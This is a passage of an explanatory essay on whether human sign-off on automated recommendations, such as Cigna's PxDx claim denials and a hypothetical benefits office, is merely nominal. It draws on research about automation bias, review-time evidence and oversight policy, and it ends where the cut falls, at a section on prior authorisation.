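# Evidence that human approval of automated recommendations has become nominal

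## What it means for human approval to be nominal

Many automated systems produce recommendations, which are outputs that take effect only if a person, the reviewer, approves them. For example, a health insurer's software marks a claim for denial and a doctor signs the denial, or a military system proposes a target and an officer accepts it. Staff at welfare agencies and social media companies review recommendations about claimants and posts in much the same way. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often ask permission before they run a command. People usually call this arrangement "human in the loop".

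Approval is nominal when a reviewer gives it and it is recorded, but the reviewer would have approved the recommendation even if it had been wrong. Critics tend to infer this when reviews take seconds and reviewers approve nearly everything. How far those signs support the inference is disputed. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that people now use "human in the loop" to suggest safety without examining closely enough what the human oversight consists of, and they compare this to greenwashing.

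### One recommendation, from output to log

In a hypothetical benefits office that helps people with their rent, software compares claimants' declared earnings with employers' payroll data overnight. For one claimant, a part-time cleaner, it finds £412 of undeclared wages and recommends stopping her payments. The wages belong to another woman of the same name. In the morning the case reaches a reviewer, whose screen shows the claimant's name, the recommended action, a one-line reason ("undeclared earnings") and two buttons, Approve and Reject. The reviewer would have to open a link to see the payroll entry, which has a date of birth that does not match the cleaner's. The reviewer presses Approve, and the software stops the payment and sends a letter.

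The office's log now holds the case number, the recommendation, the reviewer's user name, the times at which she opened the case and pressed the button, and the word "approved". It does not show whether she looked at the payroll entry, what she made of it, or whether she believed that her manager would accept a refusal. Even the times are ambiguous, since she could have spent the nine minutes reading the case or talking on the phone. The log also has no field to show that the recommendation was wrong, which is the fact that matters most to the cleaner. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, reports the same problem with the logs those systems keep, saying that a log "records production without establishing correctness".

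The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, specifies a detailed record for when a reviewer changes an agent's output: the original version, the exact changes, the reviewer's name and reasons, the time, and an optional flag for whether the reviewer reworded the decision or replaced it. An approval without changes has no edit to record, and these are the approvals that may be nominal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring reviewers to document a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Written reasons help only to a point, because a hurried reviewer can paste the same sentence into every case.

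### The counterfactual test

Approval is nominal if the outcome would have been the same had the recommendation been wrong. In the cleaner's case, the recommendation was wrong and her payment stopped anyway. Now suppose that the wages really were hers, so that when the reviewer sees the same screen and clicks Approve, the office reaches the right result. The approval is still nominal if the reviewer would also have clicked Approve with a stranger's wages on file.

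The idea has a philosophical ancestor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to say when people control a machine, and they illustrate it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off, and concludes that Federer has won. He has. But rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, yet the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's account it is not knowledge. Carried over to approval, Nozick's two conditions become:

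- if the recommendation were wrong, the reviewer would not approve it;
- if the recommendation were right, the reviewer would approve it.

Nominal approval fails the first condition. A reviewer who rejected everything would meet the first condition but fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their version "tracking" and apply it to whole systems of people and machines, and to the moral reasons those systems should respond to. Testing a single reviewer is a narrower use of the idea. They also accept that no system tracks these reasons perfectly, and that someone has to decide how reliable tracking must be for a given purpose.

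This test is easily confused with asking what would have happened if the reviewer had been absent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process can produce no decision, and calls such a person a "gate". The benefits reviewer meets that definition, because the cleaner's payment would have continued if she had gone home sick. Her click is necessary for a decision, but her judgement has no influence on what is decided. The paper concludes that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is in the loop but is not an overseer. It also argues that such a perfunctory gate could satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee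 high-risk systems effectively.

Approval can be nominal even when the reviewer is diligent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that review can remain in place as nominal oversight when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A conscientious reviewer whose screen omits the date of birth will approve the cleaner's case however carefully they consider it. Another may spot the mismatch but approve anyway because the office does not tolerate refusals. Approval can also be nominal for one kind of error and real for another. The same person might let every payroll mix-up through and still stop a letter to a claimant whose recorded age is 140.

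### Abolished, quick and considered review

Some agencies have removed the reviewer entirely, as Australia did with Robodebt, its automated scheme for raising welfare debts. This may feel no different from nominal approval to the person who receives the debt letter, but it is much easier to establish. A description of the workflow is enough to show that nobody reviews the output before the letter is sent, whereas nominal approval looks on paper like approval that works. A veto window, in which the software acts unless someone objects within a set time, falls between nominal approval and having no reviewer. Baum and Laux treat this as a change in the person's causal role, since silence now lets the action go ahead.

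A quick review can still change the outcome. ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per case for doctors at the American insurer Cigna drew attention because it seems too short for any judgement, but some errors are visible at a glance. If the benefits software recommends closing a claim because the claimant has died, and the screen shows that she telephoned the office an hour ago, an experienced reviewer can refuse almost at once.

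A reviewer may also approve a recommendation because they have checked it and agree with it. Suppose a colleague in the same office opens the payroll entry, compares the dates of birth, rings the employer, finds that the wages do belong to the claimant, and approves. The basic log entry will match the one in the cleaner's case apart from the times. Baum and Laux discuss the related case of an overseer who watches closely and chooses not to step in. The result is the same as it would have been without the overseer, but the overseer would have stopped a defective one. This is not true of nominal approval, but no single approval of a correct recommendation can reveal the difference.

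### The basic measures

An office can estimate the missing fact from many cases. Suppose the benefits software issued 1,000 recommendations in March, and a senior caseworker later rechecked all of them against the original documents.

| Measure | Meaning | The benefits office in March |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of recommendations that reviewers accept unchanged | 988 of 1,000, or 98.8% |
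| Override | A reviewer's decision to reject or change a recommendation | A reviewer notices the wrong date of birth and presses Reject; 12 overrides in all |
| System error rate | Share of recommendations that are wrong by a stated standard | 50 of 1,000 failed the recheck, or 5% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override | 10 of those 50, or 20% |
| False override | An override of a recommendation that was right | A reviewer rejects a correct finding because she misread a payslip; 2 in all |

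These quantities fit together. Write *e* for the system error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override (here 2 of 950, about 0.2%). Then

approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

which for March gives 1 − [0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.002], or about 98.8%. The log supplies the left-hand side and nothing else. The counterfactual test concerns *c*, and to learn *c* the office had to find out which recommendations were wrong. In March 40 wrong recommendations went through with a person's approval. Only in an extreme case does the log come close to settling the matter: if reviewers override nothing, and a separate check shows that some of the recommendations were wrong, the catch rate is zero.

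More overrides do not mean better review. Suppose a reviewer rejects 50 of the 1,000 cases at random to look busy. Her approval rate falls to 95%, which makes her seem more vigilant than a rate of 98.8% would, but on average she stops only two or three of the 50 errors (5%) and wrongly rejects about 47 sound recommendations. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a high correction rate as a sign of good oversight and recommends qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

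Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the reviewer's job as signal detection, which means picking out cues of a problem from everything else on the screen. They say the cue has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The cleaner's date of birth was technically available, one click away. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and a catch rate alone doesn't measure severity. The ten errors a reviewer catches might all be misspelt street names, while the 40 she misses cost people their rent.

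### Automation bias

One long-studied reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. In the benefits office, a reviewer shows this bias by seeing the wrong date of birth in the payroll entry and approving anyway because "the system has checked". The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a widely used definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues replace a person's own vigilant search for information. The term covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as in the cleaner's case. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem, such as an underpayment, because the software didn't flag it. Approval logs bear mainly on commission errors, since reviewers have nothing to approve when the software makes no recommendation.

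The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, indicates the size of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust; of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Readers could also reject a bad suggestion and choose another wrong rating, so they may have rejected bad suggestions more often than the 19.8% and 45.5% indicate. The setting was artificial,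 and the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital. Still, qualified people with the image in front of them accepted advice that they could often have seen was wrong.

Automation bias is one of several causes of nominal approval. Approval can also be nominal because the reviewer has no authority to refuse, even if their judgement is sound. The bias can also change over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a person's independence from a machine erodes with exposure, so a review that worked in its first month may have stopped working by its twelfth.

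### Why it matters for AI that only advises

Some researchers have proposed limiting advanced AI to answering, predicting or advising because they think this is safer than letting it act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some aim. The agent then executes the action, while the tool shows it, with the reasoning, to a person who can use or discard it. Karnofsky judged the tool "far more safe". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with stated probabilities. They consider understanding "intrinsically safer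 than acting".

Much of this case rests on the system having no goals of its own, and so no motive to deceive, which nominal approval doesn't change. The rest depends on a person making the decision. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, in which case the user has to notice the error to prevent harm. If the user approves whatever comes up, the recommendation is in effect the decision, and the tool's second step only delays its execution. One reader of the reprint illustrated this with mock code in which a program works out a plan for peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. Errors are harder to notice in long, fluent advice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, observes that an analyst can properly verify an AI-written analysis only by redoing the work the system was supposed to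 save. In medicine, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "they advise" accurately describes how AI systems will function on a busy ward, given automation bias. European law has already moved some way towards treating recommendations as decisions. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision.

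## Three views of what fast, near-total approval shows

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 requests for payment that they rejected in two months of 2022, according to company documents that ProPublica examined with another news organisation, The Capitol Forum. People disagree about what figures like these show. Investigative reporters, patients who have sued insurers and some regulators conclude that nobody really decided the cases. People who design and run the automated systems answer that good software and an efficient workflow produce quick agreement. Many researchers who study automation hold that people cannot do the reviewer's job, so a rule requiring human review gives false assurance.

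### The records show that nobody decided

This reading compares the speed of approval with what a review should involve. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and apply medical expertise. Nobody can do all of that in 1.2 seconds. Former Cigna employees said that the doctors never saw the patients' records and signed denials in batches, and one doctor put the pace at 50 denials in ten seconds. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds met the state's standard of a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator was more guarded, saying that the doctors would struggle to comply with state law if they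 were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. The employees' testimony is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the timing, because it describes which steps the doctors skipped.

Wagner (2019) makes the legal scholar's version of the argument in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, which uses "quasi-automation" to mean a process that is automatic in all but form, with a person included as a rubber stamp. Wagner's main worry is that a company can escape several protections, including the European right to an explanation of an automated decision, by adding a person who changes nothing. Baum and Laux see the same kind of legal loophole in Article 22. Wagner told a Canadian parliamentary committee that somebody looks the decision over for "three to five seconds" and that the purpose is to evade regulation (testimony reproduced at openparliament.ca).

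One of Wagner's cases is border searches, where police software combines airline booking records with purchased social media data to estimate which passengers are likely to be smugglers or terrorists. Officers can in theory ignore a tip, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow every one, partly because the police use each search, successful or not, to test and calibrate the software. The software's tips thus determine who is searched, while the officer is personally liable for mistakes. The claim is stronger than the evidence, which rests largely on conversations with people who know the system. Wagner also cites a figure of 12 seconds from the EU's border agency, but this is the average time a guard has to judge any traveller, not the time officers spend on the software's tips.

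Wagner's other two cases are drivers of partly automated cars and Facebook's outsourced moderators. The drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. The moderators have a few seconds per item. One algorithm selects the complaints they see, and another checks their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook employs them partly to give the impression that people are in charge.

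From these cases Wagner derives seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation.

| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The operator has little time for the task |
| Qualification | The operator lacks the training the task needs |
| Liability | The operator bears heavy legal liability if something goes wrong |
| Support | The operator gets little psychological or other help with exhausting or disturbing work |
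| Adaptation | The operator has to fit in with the system, when the system should serve the operator |
| Information | The operator cannot see everything relevant to the decision |
| Agency | The operator lacks authority to change the decision, or very rarely changes it |

Most of Wagner's criteria concern working conditions, which an inspector could check by visiting the office. Wagner sets no thresholds, so an inspector could use the criteria to rank two workplaces but not to determine how many seconds of review are enough. The last criterion goes beyond its source. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, had asked that human oversight be more than a "token gesture" and that the overseer have the authority and competence to change the decision. Wagner adds that the overseer should regularly change decisions, and treats very rare disagreement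 as strong evidence of too little agency. However, a reviewer who rejects cases at random would also meet this added requirement.

Wagner still believes in human review, and proposes applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems so that a token reviewer no longer shields the company. Companies would then have a reason to give reviewers enough time, training and information to make real decisions.

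### Quick agreement comes from a sound system

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the team that built Cigna's system, defended it to ProPublica on grounds of cost. The software marks a claim for denial when the treatment isn't on Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for the diagnosis. Muney says it picks out claims that Cigna already had a right to refuse. Cigna used to pay many of the cheaper ones because having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor reject it could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as the claim itself. Checking each mismatch by hand would require hiring many more doctors, which Muney calls inefficient. Insurers argue that everyone benefits when they spend less on unneeded care.

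This view rests on a sensible principle. Software can check whether a code appears on a list more reliably than a tired person can, and a doctor who spends an hour confirming mismatches has an hour less for disputed operations. Rare overrides don't by themselves show poor review, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the output of a system that erred once in a thousand cases.

The defence of fast approval has two versions, which need different evidence. In the first, the reviewer does judge each case, quickly, and agrees because the recommendation is right. Cigna's official position is closer to this one, since the company called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The Israeli military similarly denies that its officers merely ratified a machine's choice of targets in Gaza. In the second version, nobody judges the individual case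 or needs to. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims on the list, which concedes that the approval is nominal. People at Cigna exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote the list, so this version depends on showing that the list is good.

Muney's version is coherent, and in some ways more candid than the company's. But if all the judgement is in the list, the doctor's signature adds nothing for the patient and serves only to satisfy rules that require a doctor's review. A list that is reasonable in general can also be wrong about a particular person. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, because it considered the test medically unnecessary. The test had found the deficiency that his own doctor suspected.

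Defenders answer that patients can appeal such denials. Cigna adds that these reviews take place after treatment, so a mistake may leave the patient with a bill but doesn't prevent care. But an appeals process catches only the errors that patients contest. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of patients would appeal. If patients with wrongful denials appealed at that rate, 95% of the errors would stand. They may well appeal more often because they have better grounds, but former employees said that many people simply pay a bill of a few hundred dollars. Van Terheyden lost a first appeal because the records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the blood test was meant to check for one. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. In other settings people can't appeal at all, such as when an army wrongly marks someone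 as a target.

### People cannot do the job

The critics and the defenders of Cigna's system both assume that a reviewer with enough time could provide a useful check. Doubts about this are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what is left for human operators to do after engineers automate an industrial process. The operators have to check that the system is working properly and, when it isn't, step in or call someone who can.

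Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People required to click Approve may likewise do so without noticing what they are approving.

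Even an attentive operator can't retrace a computer's reasoning in real time, because engineers install a computer when it can weigh more factors, faster and more precisely than a person. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". The operator's knowledge also fades without practice. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen in a benefits office, where caseworkers who used to calculate entitlements themselves may sense that a figure is wrong, but successors who have only ever approved the software's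 figures may not.

These arguments fit some kinds of approval better than others. The half-hour limit comes from people watching for rare events, whereas a reviewer receives separate cases and has to answer each one. Still, a long run of correct recommendations may dull attention just as much. Some checks, such as comparing two dates of birth, also don't require a reviewer to outthink a computer. Oversight is harder when the software does the analysis itself. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that a person can oversee a narrow tool by asking whether its output makes sense in a wider context that the person knows, but that general-purpose AI takes over the analyst's own reasoning. The paper calls the human-in-the-loop principle "conceptually incoherent" for many such tasks, because an agency can get the full savings only by relaxing the oversight.

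Bainbridge was less pessimistic than the phrase "impossible task" suggests. She recommends automatic alarms, regular spells of manual control, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also notes that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not short of time. She warns against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. That warning is relevant to planted errors, which are wrong recommendations that an organisation inserts to see whether reviewers catch them.

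Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, partly explains why organisations might keep reviewers even if they can do so little. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. This can happen by accident or by design.

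Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Later accounts gave more weight to the design of the control room and to managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and skimped on valve testing.

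The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone. Elish also describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for something close to an approval button, in which cars would change lanes by themselves once the driver pressed the turn signal to approve.

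Elish acknowledges that some systems have no moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish's article is also about public blame, chiefly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Nor can an investigator infer nominal approval from misplaced blame, because people can be wrongly blamed both when they change nothing and when they make the outcome worse. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, overrode an automatic safety system and made the accident worse.

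*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume that they can, having a human reviewer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

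Wagner wants to see reviewers disagree with the machine regularly, but Green replies that people's overrides of algorithms often make the results worse. This gives some support to people like Muney, and Green accepts that certain decisions are best left mostly to an algorithm. The evidence is mixed, however, and Green cites research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues as a counterexample.

Green's remedy is to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main safeguard. It has two stages:

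- The agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must produce empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work.
- The public must be able to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they win approval.

Under this scheme, before relying on caseworkers to approve every stopped payment, a benefits office would have to find out whether they notice payroll mix-ups and then defend the result in public. The agency would bear the burden of proof before anyone lost money, whereas Wagner's criteria help a critic challenge a system already in use.

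Legislators have mostly kept to the older approach. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in federal and state policy on public-sector AI in the United States. Among scholars, Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes as far as Green. The paper considers the aims behind Europe's right to a human decision, from accuracy to personal dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of them. It recommends other legal mechanisms to protect human agency, because a person in the loop is not enough.

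*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) comes closest to a rebuttal. It argues that oversight works when the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the benefits office, this means that the Reject button stops the letter, and that the reviewer can see and understand the mismatched date of birth, is alert enough to act on it, and wants to catch mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these four conditions and looks at how a better screen could help meet them, while noting that overseers also need lasting motivation.

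If that is right, many of the failures that Green collects show badly arranged oversight, which an employer could fix. But the claim that oversight works under these conditions is nearly true by definition, since a person who knows about a danger, can stop it, is in control of themselves and wants to stop it will usually do so. Green could accept this and still doubt that a public agency will meet the conditions across thousands of cases a week, or that anyone can meet the second condition when the reviewer can't understand the software's reasoning. Green's later remarks leave room for both explanations. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports him citing overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, which more staff would relieve, and also the possibility that people are not good at making some decisions, such as whether to ban a Gmail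 account.

### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a wrongful denial matters compared with the cost of preventing it, but much of it is about facts an investigator could establish.

- *Did the reviewer have enough time?* Reporters and regulators treat a few seconds as proof that no judgement took place, and defenders say that a simple mismatch needs no more. Haste does not always produce agreement. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 study in which operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.
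- *What could the reviewer check, and could they refuse?* For Wagner, missing information or authority is enough to make a process quasi-automated, however long the review lasts. Muney can reply that a reviewer needs no file if the rule is sound.
- *Does near-total agreement reflect an accurate system?* The defence of quick approval depends on a low system error rate.
- *Do the errors get caught?* If reviewers or appeals catch most of them, speed matters little. If they don't, the critics are right about the outcome even where a reviewer honestly tried.
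- *Would better conditions help?* Wagner expects time, training and authority to turn a rubber stamp into a decision-maker. Green doubts that this is generally true and wants each agency to prove it. If reviewers with ample time and full information still miss most errors, then a law that demands "meaningful" review asks for something people cannot provide.

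## Whether a few seconds leave room for a judgement

Review time is often easy to obtain because many review systems record it automatically. The best-known figure, Cigna's 1.2 seconds, is hard to interpret because it is an average over claims that doctors reportedly signed in bulk. Cigna also disputes the figure.

### How Cigna's doctors came to sign the denials

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A claim carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the two codes match an entry on Cigna's list, the software can approve payment by itself. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and passes it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Two former Cigna doctors complained to ProPublica that the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

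An internal presentation from 2014 suggests that denials were largely determined once a test was on the list. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test that can detect nerve damage in people with diabetes or autoimmune diseases. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. They could make this estimate before any doctor had seen a claim. That is reasonable if the codes are enough to decide each case, but then the medical director has little to contribute.

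Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. In the first two months of 2022, one director denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the company's total of just over 300,000 covers the same two months, these three doctors issued most of the denials. ProPublica did not report how often doctors rejected the software's recommended denials, so the approval rate is unknown.

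Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, cheap services. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the company says the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and uses no artificial intelligence. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a Cigna statement that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies such a claim, and that other insurers and government health programmes have long used similar reviews. However, ProPublica reported that the government programmes automatically stop payment for wrongly coded claims but don't reject them on medical grounds.

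Alan Muney defended the design on grounds of cost and said the list was also meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. He is certain it has saved billions of dollars. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, doubted that its purpose was to approve claims, since Cigna had already been paying them. Some executives had wondered whether such quick denials were legal. One who helped conceive the programme said they sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who approved it.

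### What an average of 1.2 seconds can mean

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. One doctor had two months to handle 121,000 files. Reading each file for two minutes would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

Cigna has called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but the number of denials provides a check that doesn't depend on it. January and February 2022 had 41 weekdays. If the busiest director worked eight hours on each of them and did nothing except PxDx, she had 328 hours, or just under 10 seconds per claim. Doubling her hours would still give her less than 20 seconds. So unless the count is also wrong, her average was far below two minutes.

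Neither figure is a measured time for any particular claim. One former doctor's account of 50 denials in 10 seconds works out at 0.2 seconds each, but the doctor clicked once for the whole batch. An average can also hide very uneven attention. Suppose a director receives a batch of 1,000 claims, opens ten files, reads each for two minutes, finds nothing wrong and signs all 1,000 denials. She has spent 20 minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, but 990 of the claims got no review. The average would be the same if she had spent the 20 minutes reading the coverage policy or talking on the phone.

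The average does limit how many claims can have had a longer look. If the mean review time is *m*, then

share of claims reviewed for at least *t* seconds ≤ *m* / *t*

because otherwise those claims alone would use up more than the total time. (Mathematicians call this Markov's inequality.) With a mean of 1.2 seconds, at most 12% of the claims can have had ten seconds, and at most 1% can have had two minutes. However the directors divided their time, at least 297,000 of 300,000 patients got less than two minutes of a doctor's attention.

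### A floor from reading speed

Reading speed gives a less arbitrary standard than two minutes. An investigator can divide the number of words a reviewer had to read by the fastest plausible reading speed to get the shortest time in which the reviewer could have read them. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses this approach to study how judges in Utah review police applications for search warrants. It cites a meta-analysis that puts the average adult's silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Because judges may read faster, the paper also uses speeds of up to 650 words a minute, which is about as fast as people can scan a page for particular words.

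| Time available | Words read at 238 a minute | Words read at 650 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 5 | 13 |
| 10 seconds | 40 | 108 |
| 1 minute | 238 | 650 |
| 3 minutes | 714 | 1,950 |
| 4 minutes | 952 | 2,600 |

A double-spaced page holds about 250 words, so even the fastest reader needs 23 seconds to read one. That rules out any reading of medical records for the great majority of PxDx denials, though not a glance at two codes. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side of a lawsuit over PxDx summarises its case, Cigna says that the directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". A doctor who knew the policy by heart might compare two codes in a second or so, but the former doctor's rate of 50 claims in 10 seconds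 is too fast even for that. If each claim's line on the screen held only six words, the batch would contain 300 words and take 28 seconds to read at the highest speed.

An estimate of the minimum review time depends more on which text the reviewer is assumed to read than on the assumed reading speed. If the estimate assumes the whole file, a reviewer who needed only one line of it will seem to have decided too quickly. Defenders of quick review can fairly ask critics to specify which words the reviewer had to see.

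If a review is shorter than a properly chosen minimum reading time, the reviewer can't have read the material in full. But a longer review may include no reading at all. In the Utah records, one judge denied an application 126 days after opening it, presumably without spending those days on the text. If an employer imposed a minimum review time, reviewers might therefore just leave cases open longer while they do something else. The minimum reading time also doesn't include time for thought. A person could read about 80 words at ordinary speed in the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target in Gaza, but we can't infer from this what the officers had to check.

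### What the courts have decided

Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article, and another group brought a similar case in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claim against Cigna for the unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that the system never handled their claims, and they offered no evidence that it had.

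Two other claims survived. The first is that Cigna breached its duty to plan members, whose plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors operated the system. Drozd answered that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The second concerns a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd relied on the timing for this claim, writing that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

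Drozd came close to treating a nominal approval as no approval. But at this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. He ruled that 1.2 seconds would be too short, but the patients still have to prove that allegation. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

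Evidence exchanged in the lawsuit may show how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds, which ProPublica didn't explain. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had been questioning its witnesses under oath since April, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They planned to question the last corporate representative from 13 to 15 October. The proposed timetable gave the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, with further briefs due by 15 March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

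### Four minutes for treatment that has not happened yet

PxDx reviews take place after treatment. For expensive drugs and operations, insurers often require approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, and a denial can prevent the treatment. Cigna's nurses may approve these requests, but a medical director has to sign a denial. The recommendation therefore comes from a person, which makes these reviews a useful comparison with PxDx at Cigna.

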